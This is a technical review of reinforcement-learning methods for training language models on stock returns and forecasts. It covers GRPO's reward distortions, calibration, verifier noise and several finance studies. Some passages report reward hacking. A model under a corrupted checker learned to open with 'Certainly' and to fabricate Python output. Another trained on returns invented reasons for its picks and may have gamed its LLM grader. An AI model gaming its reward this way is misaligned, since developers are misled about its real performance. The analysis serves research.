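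With the signed return as reward, the division also leaves only the sign of the return y, because every reward in the group is y or −y and the standard deviation is therefore proportional to the size of y. Suppose a type of announcement is followed by a 10% gain with probability 0.4 and a 5% loss otherwise. The average return is 0.4 × 10% − 0.6 × 5% = +1%, so "up" is the profitable answer. The table shows the advantage of "up" when half the rollouts say "up" and half say "down".

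| Outcome | Probability | Advantage of "up", average subtracted | Advantage of "up", GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares gain 10% | 40% | +10 | +1 |
| Shares lose 5% | 60% | −5 | −1 |
| Average | | +1 | −0.2 |

GRPO therefore trains the model to say "down", which loses 1% on average. "Down" would be the right answer if the developer wanted the more likely direction, but then there would be no reason to use returns as the reward.

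The same thing happens with the contract that investors already gave an 80% chance of winning. If the reward equals the return, always predicting a win earns zero on average. But after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, predicting a win has an average advantage of +0.6 in a group split evenly between the two predictions.

Larger or more varied rewards do not solve the problem. El Mansouri and colleagues show that GRPO cancels any linear rescaling, so multiplying all returns by 100 changes nothing. If the model chooses a position between −1 and 1 and its reward is the position times the return, the return's size still cancels because it multiplies every reward in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two rollouts, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards,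 whatever the reward is.

With returns, the division does keep a single 50% crash from dominating an update. When returns are spread symmetrically around the effect of the news, the model still learns the right direction, though more slowly.

### Proper scoring rules

A model that answers "up" or "down" can't express doubt. A developer can ask for a probability instead, but then needs a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse:

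$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(q,Y)] > \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[S(p,Y)] \quad \text{for every } p \ne q$$

Here q is the true probability, p is any other forecast, Y is the outcome and S is the score. The two most common examples are the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, negated when used as a reward. Turtel and colleagues used the logarithm.

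One natural reward, the probability the model gave to whatever happened, lacks this property. The table compares the average rewards for an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Forecast | Probability given to the outcome | Logarithmic score | Negative Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 | −0.250 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.61 | −0.210 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.76 | −0.250 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −1.39 | −0.294 |

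The first reward keeps rising as the forecast becomes more extreme, so it trains the model to be certain. The other two are highest at 70% and differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. The logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, while the squared error can't exceed 1.

A proper scoring rule doesn't remove the noise in a single outcome. A correct forecast of 70% still scores poorly three times in ten, and the model needs many events to learn that 70% was right.

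### How GRPO produces overconfidence

GRPO can train a model to give the wrong probabilities even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec compared it with three alternatives, using the logarithmic score as the reward for all four. The first was GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The second, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group. The third, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate model to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction.

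In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 synthetic yes-or-no questions in 20 categories and gave each category a randomly chosen probability of "yes". They trained a minimal model to state a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With GRPO, the model learned to state 99% for every category whose true probability was above one half and 1% for every category below. With the other three methods, its answers came close to the true probabilities.

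The second experiment used real biological data from an earlier study, which had reduced the activity of about 2,000 genes with a technique called CRISPR interference and measured the effects on individual cells. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, had to state the probability that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The effect was strong in half the cases, and the genes used for testing were absent from the training data.

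To measure calibration, Bereket and Leskovec sorted the forecasts into ten bins and compared the average forecast in each bin with how often the event occurred. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. The ranking score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a strong effect received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case without one.

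| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Ranking score, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy, which depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, is almost identical, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The CRISPR comparison may exaggerate GRPO's error somewhat, because Bereket and Leskovec tested the GRPO model after the same number of passes as the others, although its validation score had begun to fall early in training.

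The cause is that the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and two rollouts forecast 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores 0.25 higher. If it doesn't, the 90% forecast scores 1.10 lower. On average, the more extreme forecast does worse:

$$0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.3 \times 1.10 \approx -0.15$$

GRPO divides each gap by the spread of scores in the group, which turns both gaps into the same size. The 90% forecast then wins 70% of the time and loses 30% of the time by equal amounts, so training favors it. For larger groups, the expected advantage of a forecast p̂ is approximately

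$$\frac{p\,\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} + \frac{(1-p)\,\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

Here p is the true probability, r(p̂, 1) and r(p̂, 0) are the scores if the event does or does not happen, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rollouts' scores in each case. When most forecasts are above 50%, scores vary more if the event doesn't happen, so σ₀ is larger than σ₁ and the penalty for overconfidence gets less weight. The imbalance grows as the forecasts become more extreme.

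Leaving out the division fixes this. The expected advantage is then (G − 1)/G times the true advantage, which changes only the size of the updates. RLOO removes that factor too. Bereket and Leskovec also tested clipping, a common limit on how far one batch can change the model, and found no effect on calibration.

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with several possible answers. For large groups, GRPO pushes the forecast toward a distorted target:

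$$\tilde q(k) \propto \frac{q(k)}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}$$

where q(k) is the true probability of answer k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the scores if k turns out to be correct. If an event has a 70% chance and scores vary twice as much when it doesn't happen, the target is about 82%. With more than two answers, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between answers. In their training runs on real events, the division made forecasts too extreme. It steadily worsened both the logarithmic and Brier scores and left accuracy about the same, as in the CRISPR experiment.

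### How much noise has training survived?

Most research on imperfect rewards concerns mathematics and programming, where researchers can add errors to a reliable checker and measure the damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models on short Python problems and reversed all the test results for a random share of the groups. El Mansouri and colleagues reversed the rewards of individual answers to school mathematics problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) replaced correct answers in the training data with a model's own wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies, including one by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for whole questions. The table gives the loss compared with clean training.

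| Study | Type of error | Error rate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups, new errors on each pass | 20% | Under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Whole groups, new errors on each pass | 30% | About 2 |
| Lv and colleagues | Whole questions | 40% | 3.8 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single answers | 10% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones | 4.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Single answers | 30% of wrong answers, 40% of right ones | 12.1 |
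| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong answers | 10% | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed wrong answers | 100% | 9.8 |

The losses are not directly comparable, because the models, tests and training lengths differ. Even so, errors that affect a whole group seem to do less damage. Such an error reverses every advantage in the group, and if it occurs with probability η, the average advantage is still (1 − 2η) times the correct one. An error in a single answer changes how the answers rank against each other. In the Python experiments, with an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 with whole-group errors and 0.863 with errors in single answers, against 0.884 for clean training. (The single-answer figure comes from only two runs.)

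Luck in share prices affects the whole group, so it is the less harmful kind of noise. The comparison with Plesner and colleagues is less encouraging in other ways, because they drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, whereas a past price move never changes. Their results also worsened substantially at an error rate of 40%, and luck flips 42.5% of labels for the average firm. Only the least volatile stocks clearly have error rates in the range where training lost little.

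Zhu and Kang kept the same wrong answers throughout training, which is closer to training on past events. They also found that earlier studies had underestimated the damage from noise, because at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one widely used dataset were correct. However, the model already tended to give the wrong answers they used, which made those answers easy to learn. Luck in prices is unrelated to what the model tends to answer, so it may do less harm at the same error rate.

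The effect of noise also depends heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In another study Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Some of the apparent tolerance for noise may therefore come from what a model already knew, which would help less with news about events after its training data ended.

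If a developer knows the error rates, a correction can restore the average reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points with real automated graders by correcting the reward for noise. The correction magnifies the noise as much as the signal (tenfold for labels that are right 55% of the time), so it does not reduce the number of events needed. Zhu and Kang found that corrections of this type did not help with fixed wrong answers.

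### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Random errors reward no particular behavior, so they mostly slow training down. Errors that consistently reward a particular behavior can teach the model that behavior. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this using arithmetic problems and a checker corrupted in controlled ways. Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% mostly delayed learning, with some loss of final accuracy in one case.

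A later experiment used a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write something that looked like a Python program and to invent the program's output.

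The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were close to the correct number. Accepting only those on one side of it meant fewer errors at the start, but the trained model did worse, probably because the checker now pushed it to overestimate or underestimate. For behavior such as using a certain word, Egashira and colleagues found that two things mattered most. One is how often the model already shows the behavior before training. The other is the behavior's conditional advantage,

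$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

where Sₜ is the set of answers that show behavior t and A* is the advantage each would have under a correct checker. Common behavior with a negative C leads to collapse, because rewarding it teaches the model something that conflicts with the task. If C is positive, accuracy usually stops improving at a lower level.

Wrongly rejecting good answers does less lasting damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. Models also don't exploit some systematic errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), tests that passed some faulty code kept rewarding it during training, but the share of faulty code did not grow.

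A share price does not depend on how the model words its answer, so the model cannot raise its reward by using certain keywords, but it can still exploit patterns in the events. Biases that inflate a model's test score, such as a preference for high-beta stocks or a memory of past prices, can also raise its reward in training. They may be easier to learn than how a lawsuit affects a company's value, in which case training reinforces them instead. Luck can have the same effect when many events share it. In a good year for chipmakers, the model is rewarded for predicting "up" for every chipmaker, and because the effective sample size is small, thousands of announcements may not correct the error.

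*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that average training reward can rise while true performance falls, and that even a complete record of training may not be enough to tell how often the model is right. Some independent source of correct answers is therefore necessary. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in every ten largely restored learning where accuracy had merely stopped improving, but preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second step.

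## What happened when language models were trained on stock returns?

Several research groups have trained language models on actual stock returns, most using GRPO. The models usually scored better after training, but it is less clear that they became better judges of news, because the tests were short and some of the scores rewarded things other than judging news.

### From returns to rewards

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write an analysis of a stock and end it with one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their first version rewarded the model based on the stock's excess return (its return minus the market's) and the format of the analysis. Training was unstable because the model kept switching between satisfying the format and guessing at returns. The final version trains format, evidence and decisions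 in separate stages and replaces the excess return with a label.

The label combines price changes over 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by its recent volatility:

$$x = 0.3\,\frac{R_3}{V_3} + 0.5\,\frac{R_7}{V_7} + 0.2\,\frac{R_{15}}{V_{15}}$$

The highest 15% of values are labeled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", the next 38% "hold", the next 12% "sell" and the lowest 3% "strong sell". The model gets a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0.75 for the right direction with the wrong strength. It loses up to 2.25 for the wrong direction.

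This label does not subtract the market's return. With the reward table as printed, always answering "buy" earns an average of −0.06, compared with −0.33 for "hold" and −0.92 for "sell", so "buy" is the best answer for a model that knows nothing about the company. If the table's rows and columns are swapped, as the accompanying text suggests, "buy" and "hold" are about equal. The printed algorithm also compares each day's price with earlier prices, although the text describes returns after the decision. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the model learned to report past trends.

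The test covered five large US companies and an index fund from June to August 2024, and the model gained between 2.4% and 8.1% on each. Xiao and colleagues describe these months as held out, but the training data may have included them. The total of about 100,000 examples equals 14 securities times 354 trading days times 20 versions of each prompt, and 354 trading days is the whole period from January 2024 to May 2025. Even without leakage, the model's Sharpe ratios of 0.86 to 2.72 are imprecise, because a ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2.

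Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, kept the excess return as the reward. Their model has 8 billion parameters. It reads a description of the market and chooses up to ten of 40 formulas for ranking stocks, and a fixed procedure then buys the ten stocks that rank highest. The reward r is the portfolio's return over five days minus the index's, after trading costs. A second language model looks for contradictions and invented facts in the reasoning and sets a penalty P between 0 and 1:

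$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - |r|\,P$$

Because the penalty multiplies the size of the return, bad reasoning lowers the reward on losses as well as on gains.

In 2025 the trained model earned 47.9% on S&P 500 stocks, compared with 12.9% for the untrained model and 19.3% for the index. On the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, it earned 40.6%, compared with 15.4% for the untrained model and 22.2% for the index. The US result has a Sharpe ratio of 1.62, but it takes about three years of returns to distinguish a ratio of that size from luck. Jiang and colleagues also calculated a Deflated Sharpe Ratio, the probability that a strategy is better than the luckiest of many unskilled ones. It was at most 0.89, below the usual standard of 0.95.

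The comparison strategies show how much luck can affect one year's returns. SAC, a trading algorithm that uses no language model, earned 37.6% on the S&P 500 and 9.8% on the CSI 300. Another, A2C, gained 55.7% on small US companies and lost 8.0% on small Chinese ones. Jiang and colleagues also cite two benchmarks, one run live and one covering two decades, in which language-model strategies did well in some market phases and badly in others.

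*From Feedback Loops to Policy Updates* (2026) takes the approach further by training a model to write such formulas instead of choosing among them.

### Better predictions and lower profits

In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day, based on daily prices, trading volume and technical indicators. They first trained it on past cases with the correct answers, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for using the right format. The trained model classified days more accurately than the untrained model but earned less in simulated trading.

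Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which ignores the size of price moves. Suppose Bitcoin rises 1% on nine days and falls 12% on the tenth. Betting on a rise every day would be right 90% of the time but lose about 3%, while betting on a fall every day would gain about 3% despite being right only 10% of the time. *An Adaptive Multi-Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) notes that Bitcoin fell nearly 30% within a week in May 2021.

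The explanation is plausible, but the lower profit could also be due to luck. The test used only one asset's price history, and a few days with large price moves can decide the result.

Using returns as the reward might not help, because GRPO's normalization can remove their size again. *FinSMART* (2026) presents this as an advantage, arguing that the size of a market reward is a weak signal. That is reasonable when the size is mostly due to luck, but a model trained this way can repeat the mistake in *The Losing Winner*.

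### Training on returns alone damaged the reasoning

In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick stocks from a daily summary of financial news. They paired each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as buying companies that are recovering from trouble. The reward was the return of the chosen stocks over the next ten trading days minus the return of the CSI 300, after costs. Training used Chinese news from July 2024 to June 2025. The test ran from July to October 2025, on Chinese stocks and on US stocks that the model had not trained on. *Trade-R1* shares several authors with *Alpha-R1*, so the two studies are not independent.

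One version of the model trained on returns alone. Two others also received a process check, a score for the reasoning behind a choice. To calculate it, a program finds the passages in the news that mention each chosen stock and keeps the most relevant ones. A second language model then answers three questions:

- Do the passages support the reasoning?
- Does the decision follow from the reasoning?
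- Do the passages support the decision?

The process score s is the average of the three answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieving passages first shortens the second model's input from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000. In a comparison, this gave steadier scores than showing the model the full text.

The first way of using the score adds a fixed bonus, making the reward r + 2s. The second multiplies the return by a factor that differs between gains and losses:

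$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A gain counts 1.5 times if the reasoning is perfect and 0.5 times if it is worthless. A loss counts once if the reasoning is perfect and twice if it is worthless. The table shows the results, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Return, China | Process score, China | Hallucinations, China | Return, US | Process score, US | Hallucinations, US |
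|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 17.9% | | | 10.4% | | |
| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.77 | 6.9% |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.66 | 14.1% |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| Asymmetric reward | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.78 | 8.0% |

Training on returns alone raised the return in China by 5 percentage points, but the process score fell by half and the hallucination rate rose more than tenfold. A reward that depends only on the chosen stocks does not penalize inaccurate explanations. Sun and colleagues also argue that the model had memorized recent winners and invented reasons for picking them. This may be true, but they did not compare the model with a momentum baseline, which would have tested the idea directly.

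The process check prevented the damage in China. But the same kind of score served as the reward in training and the measure in the test, so the model may partly have learned to produce what the second model scores highly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that with longer training the model might find ways around the check. The improvement did not carry over to US stocks, where the best trained version's process score was almost the same as the untrained model's.

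### Does the asymmetric reward reduce noise?

Sun and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the asymmetric reward. If a badly reasoned choice makes money by luck, its process score is close to 0, so the reward is only half the return, and the variance of the reward is a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They conclude that the formula suppresses noise when the reasoning is poor.

The argument covers only gains. Badly reasoned choices also lose money by luck, and their losses count double, which multiplies the variance by four. If returns are pure noise with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation σ, the two cases combine as follows.

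| Process score | Factor for gains | Factor for losses | Variance, compared with the plain return | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.77 | −0.60σ |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.59 | −0.20σ |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.59 | +0.20σ |

The variance is higher than the plain return's at every process score. The formula also magnifies the signal, because a small true effect on the return changes the average reward by 1.25 times as much. But the standard deviation of the noise grows by at least the same factor (the square root of 1.56 is 1.25), so the signal-to-noise ratio never improves.

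Rewriting the formula shows what it does instead:

$$G(r,s) = 1.25\,r + |r|\,(s - 0.75)$$

The first term is the ordinary return. The second is a bonus for good reasoning that grows with the size of the price move, so a higher process score raises the reward as much after a loss as after an equally large gain. This design is almost the same as the penalty in *Alpha-R1*. A good reason to use it is that it gives the model a second goal that depends on its own text, but it does not make the returns less noisy.

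The asymmetry does matter. Sun and colleagues also tried multiplying the return by the process score, so that better reasoning lowers the reward whenever a choice loses money. With that reward, the process score averaged 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones, compared with about 0.97 on both with the asymmetric reward. They conclude that the model trained on the multiplied reward had learned to reason badly to reduce its losses. However, a model can't do this selectively unless it can foresee which choices will lose, so part of the gap may exist because badly reasoned choices lose more often.

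### What four months of trading can support

The returns in China varied little between runs. The standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points for the untrained model and 1.8 for the model trained on returns alone, so the 5-point difference is about 3.5 standard errors. But every run traded over the same four months, so the spread reflects random choices in sampling and training and doesn't account for luck in the market.

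Market luck is much larger. The reported returns and Sharpe ratios imply that both portfolios had annual volatility of about 31%. If their returns had a correlation of 0.95, the difference between them over four months would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The correlation would have to be above 0.99 for a 5-point difference to be statistically significant.

The portfolio replaced a tenth of its holdings each day and kept each group for ten days, so four months contain only about eight complete sets of holdings. The training data have the same limitation, because a year of ten-day returns contains about 24 non-overlapping periods, and the 15 investment styles all faced the same market in each of them.

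On US stocks, the untrained model earned more than every trained version. It returned 16.9%, compared with 15.3% for the version trained with the asymmetric reward, but that difference is well within the variation between runs. Three larger models without this training earned even more, between 18.4% and 21.3%. These results don't prove that the training did harm, but they provide no evidence that what the model learned from Chinese stocks helped it with US stocks.

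### A larger test with forecasts instead of trades

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated research environment covering 500 US stocks and about 2.1 million news articles. In each task, the model receives a stock, a date and a period of 1 to 126 trading days. It uses 11 tools to look up prices, indicators, rankings and news from before that date, then forecasts the stock's return over that period.

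The score depends on both the direction and the size of the forecast. If p is the forecast and y the actual return, a forecast in the right direction earns

$$s(p,y) = 100 \times \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

and a forecast in the wrong direction earns nothing. When the stock gains 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75, a forecast of +0.5% scores 18 and a forecast of −1% scores 0.

Guo and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 that they call AURA. The training tasks ended in December 2023. The 396 test tasks had decision dates from May 2025 to June 2026, all after Qwen3's release.

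| Model | Score | Correct direction | Agreement in size, when the direction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion parameters | 54.7 | 78.3% | 69.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.4 | 81.6% | 64.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.0 | 79.4% | 60.4 |
| AURA, 8 billion parameters | 47.0 | 72.1% | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.5 | 78.2% | 58.2 |
| Momentum baseline | 42.0 | 60.0% | 70.0 |
| Untrained, 30 billion parameters | 27.4 | 67.9% | 40.3 |
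| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 65.1% | 36.8 |

The larger AURA model doubled its score and finished 2.3 points ahead of GLM-5.3, a lead too small to rank the two models. AURA scored zero on about a fifth of the tasks and averaged 70 on the rest. If the nonzero scores have a standard deviation of 25, the standard deviation across all tasks is about 36 for AURA and 34 for GLM-5.3. Over 396 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 2.5 points if the two models' scores were uncorrelated and 1.8 points if their correlation were 0.5. Many tasks cover overlapping periods, so the real uncertainty is larger.

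### Choosing the tasks after seeing the outcomes

The model predicted the direction of stock returns correctly 80% of the time, mainly because Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on the date supported the move that followed. Although the model did not see the outcome, they used it to select the tasks. Without that selection, 80% accuracy would be astonishing for stock returns.

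Suppose the evidence suggests that 100 stocks will rise, and 55 of them do. The selection keeps those 55 and removes the other 45. A model that follows the evidence is right about every stock that remains, although its accuracy on all 100 is 55%. In effect, the selection removes cases in which a sound judgment turned out wrong by chance.

For the last period, March to June 2026, Guo and colleagues also tested the models on all 412 candidate tasks, of which 130 had passed the selection. The next table gives their results. The scores for the first two periods and for the rejected tasks were calculated from the reported averages.

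| Model | Selected tasks, first two periods | Selected tasks, last period | Rejected tasks, last period | All tasks, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion | 54.9 | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.2 |
| Momentum baseline | 41.8 | 42.5 | 21.8 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 48.9 | 38.6 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| AURA, 8 billion | 47.3 | 46.5 | 16.4 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.8 | 36.2 | 20.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.3 | 28.1 | 15.2 | 19.3 |

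The smaller AURA model ranks second on the selected tasks but falls below the momentum baseline when all tasks are counted. The larger model stays first, 6.8 points above momentum. If the 412 tasks were independent, the standard error of that lead would be about 2.5 points, and the lead would be statistically significant. But the tasks cover overlapping periods, and if the overlap halves the effective sample size, the lead would be just under two standard errors.

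The training data went through the same kind of selection. After learning from worked examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.7 with the selection and 34.4 without it. Removing unlucky cases makes the link between evidence and returns easier to learn, but it also teaches the model that the link is more reliable than it is.

### Do the falling scores suggest leakage?

The three frontier models lost between 15 and 45 points from the first period to the last. With about 130 tasks per period, the standard error of such a change is roughly 4 points, so even the 15-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The momentum baseline barely changed, and the AURA models lost only 2 to 3 points.

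Look-ahead leakage would produce this pattern. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 came out between June and August 2026, so their training text could include stock outcomes from the summer of 2025 but is much less likely to include those from the summer of 2026. GLM-5.3, the newest of the three, had the highest early score and the largest fall. Qwen3 came out before the first test date, so AURA could not have memorized any of the outcomes.

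The market may also have changed in a way that hurt the frontier models more. They predicted gains in about 70% of tasks, while the share of stocks that rose fell from 55% to 49%. That alone would lower their accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. The drops in score also don't perfectly follow the order of release dates, because GPT-5.6 is newer than Claude Fable 5 but its score fell less.

Guo and colleagues list the models' release dates but not their training cutoffs, which matter more. They could test for leakage directly by giving each model only a company's name and a date, as Gao and colleagues did. If leakage is the cause, the comparison over all 396 tasks is biased against AURA, and the ranking from the last period is more reliable.

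### Were the forecasts too small?

Guo and colleagues consider it a weakness of existing models that their forecasts are too small. The typical forecast was 0.14 to 0.18 times the size of the actual move for the untrained models and 0.37 to 0.44 times for the frontier models. After training, the ratio rose to 0.79 for the smaller AURA model and 0.86 for the larger one.

But a good forecast of a noisy quantity should vary less than the quantity itself, because it contains the signal and leaves out the noise. For the forecast with the smallest possible squared error,

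$$\sigma_{\text{forecast}} = \rho\,\sigma_{\text{outcome}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. With a correlation of 0.1, which is high for stock returns, forecasts should typically be a tenth as large as the actual moves. By this standard, the untrained models' forecasts were about the right size and the frontier models' were already too bold. The selected tasks may be easier to predict, but a model can't know which tasks passed a selection that used the outcome.

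The scoring rule favors bold forecasts. Suppose a stock's expected return is +0.1 standard deviations and its actual return follows a bell curve. The table shows the average score for different forecasts.

| Forecast, in standard deviations | Average score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 (the expected return) | 17 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 36 | 1.42 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 2.96 |

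The honest forecast of 0.1 has the smallest squared error but gets less than half the highest score. A model given only a stock's volatility can do almost as well as the best forecaster in the table. If it picks the direction at random and always predicts a move of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, it averages about 33 points when returns follow a bell curve and about 30 when they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme returns.

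This coin toss is harder to beat than momentum, which scored 28.3 on all candidates in the last period. The larger AURA model scored 35.2, 2 to 5 points above the coin toss, with a standard error of nearly 2, so some of that lead may be luck.

One control in the study also shows how much boldness raises the score. Guo and colleagues shuffled the smaller AURA model's forecasts among tasks with the same forecast period, so that each stock received a forecast meant for another. The shuffled forecasts got the direction right only 51% of the time but still scored 28.3, compared with 24.0 for the untrained model's own forecasts.

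Better agreement in size accounts for 84.5% of the smaller model's gain and 79% of the larger one's, by their calculation. Making every forecast bigger explains only part of the gain. Multiplying the smaller untrained model's forecasts by the best constant for each period raised its score to 34.2, still well below 47.0. AURA also learned which stocks would move a lot, as the rank correlation between predicted and actual sizes rose from 0.06 to 0.31. That is a real skill, but it can come from recognizing volatile stocks without knowing whether a piece of news is good or bad.

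### How much did the outcome reward add?

Most of the improvement came from training the models to imitate 3,631 worked examples before reinforcement learning began. Another model had written these examples knowing the actual returns, and Guo and colleagues removed those that revealed future information or used unreasonable methods. Imitation raised the smaller model's score to 40.7 and the larger one's to 46.3. Reinforcement learning, with rewards based on actual returns, then added 6.3 and 8.4 points, less than a third of the improvement. When the smaller model learned from rewards alone, it reached 25.3, barely above its starting score.

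The training method also mattered. GRPO raised the score from 40.7 to only 41.4, while a version of PPO raised it to 47.0. Guo and colleagues explain that rollouts for the same task differ in how many steps they take and what evidence they find, so the group's average is a poor standard for judging any one rollout. Their version of PPO updates its prediction of the reward at each step, based on the evidence gathered so far. Without these predictions, PPO reached only 42.0, so the predictions probably account for most of its advantage over GRPO.

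Removing the news articles lowered the smaller model's score by only 2.7 points, to 44.3, so most of its performance on these tasks did not depend on reading news.

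## Do price reactions or human experts give better labels?

A model that improves after training on stock returns might have improved more with expert labels. Few researchers have tried both kinds of label on the same task, and the cleanest comparison predates today's language models.

### Word lists learned from prices

Researchers used to measure the tone of financial text mainly by counting positive and negative words. The finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published the standard lists in 2011, with 347 positive and 2,345 negative words that they selected by hand for use with companies' annual reports.

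In *The colour of finance words*, García, Hu and Rohrer (2022) used share prices to choose the words instead. They collected 85,530 earnings calls by 3,229 US companies and measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market over the four trading days around the call. They then used an algorithm to find words associated with rises or falls. To limit the influence of luck, they ran it on 500 random samples of calls and kept a word only if its direction was the same in nearly all of them.

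García and colleagues chose earnings calls because they give a strong price signal. On the day of a call, the typical price move relative to the market is almost three times its normal size. Annual report filings and *Wall Street Journal* articles move prices much less.

They learned the lists from calls in 2006–2015 and tested them on calls in 2016–2020. The table shows how much of the variation in price reactions each list explained, together with control variables such as the size of the earnings surprise. The last two columns give the change in the price reaction when a call's positive or negative word count is one standard deviation higher.

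| Words counted | Variation explained | More positive words | More negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (controls only) | 1.7% | | |
| Only on the expert lists | 2.1% | +0.41% | −0.50% |
| Only on the price-based lists | 4.6% | +0.98% | −1.37% |
| On both | 5.4% | +1.25% | −1.56% |
| All three groups together | 6.5% | | |

The price-based words added 2.9 percentage points to what the controls explained, and the expert words added 0.4. When all three groups were in one regression, the words that only the experts had chosen showed a slight association in the wrong direction.

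Prices clearly gave better labels here, but the 2.1% probably understates how well the experts did. To compare the lists, García and colleagues removed the few dozen words that appear on both, such as "good", "strong", "decline" and "loss", and those words performed best of all. The expert lists were also made for a different kind of text. For example, they count "question" as negative, but on an earnings call it usually just means that an analyst is about to speak.

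The price-based words did somewhat better even on annual reports, for which the expert lists were designed, though reactions were so small that neither set explained much. The gap was narrower on *Wall Street Journal* articles, where the expert-only words explained 0.7% of the variation and the price-only words 1.0%. The expert words still added some explanatory power when all the groups were tested together.

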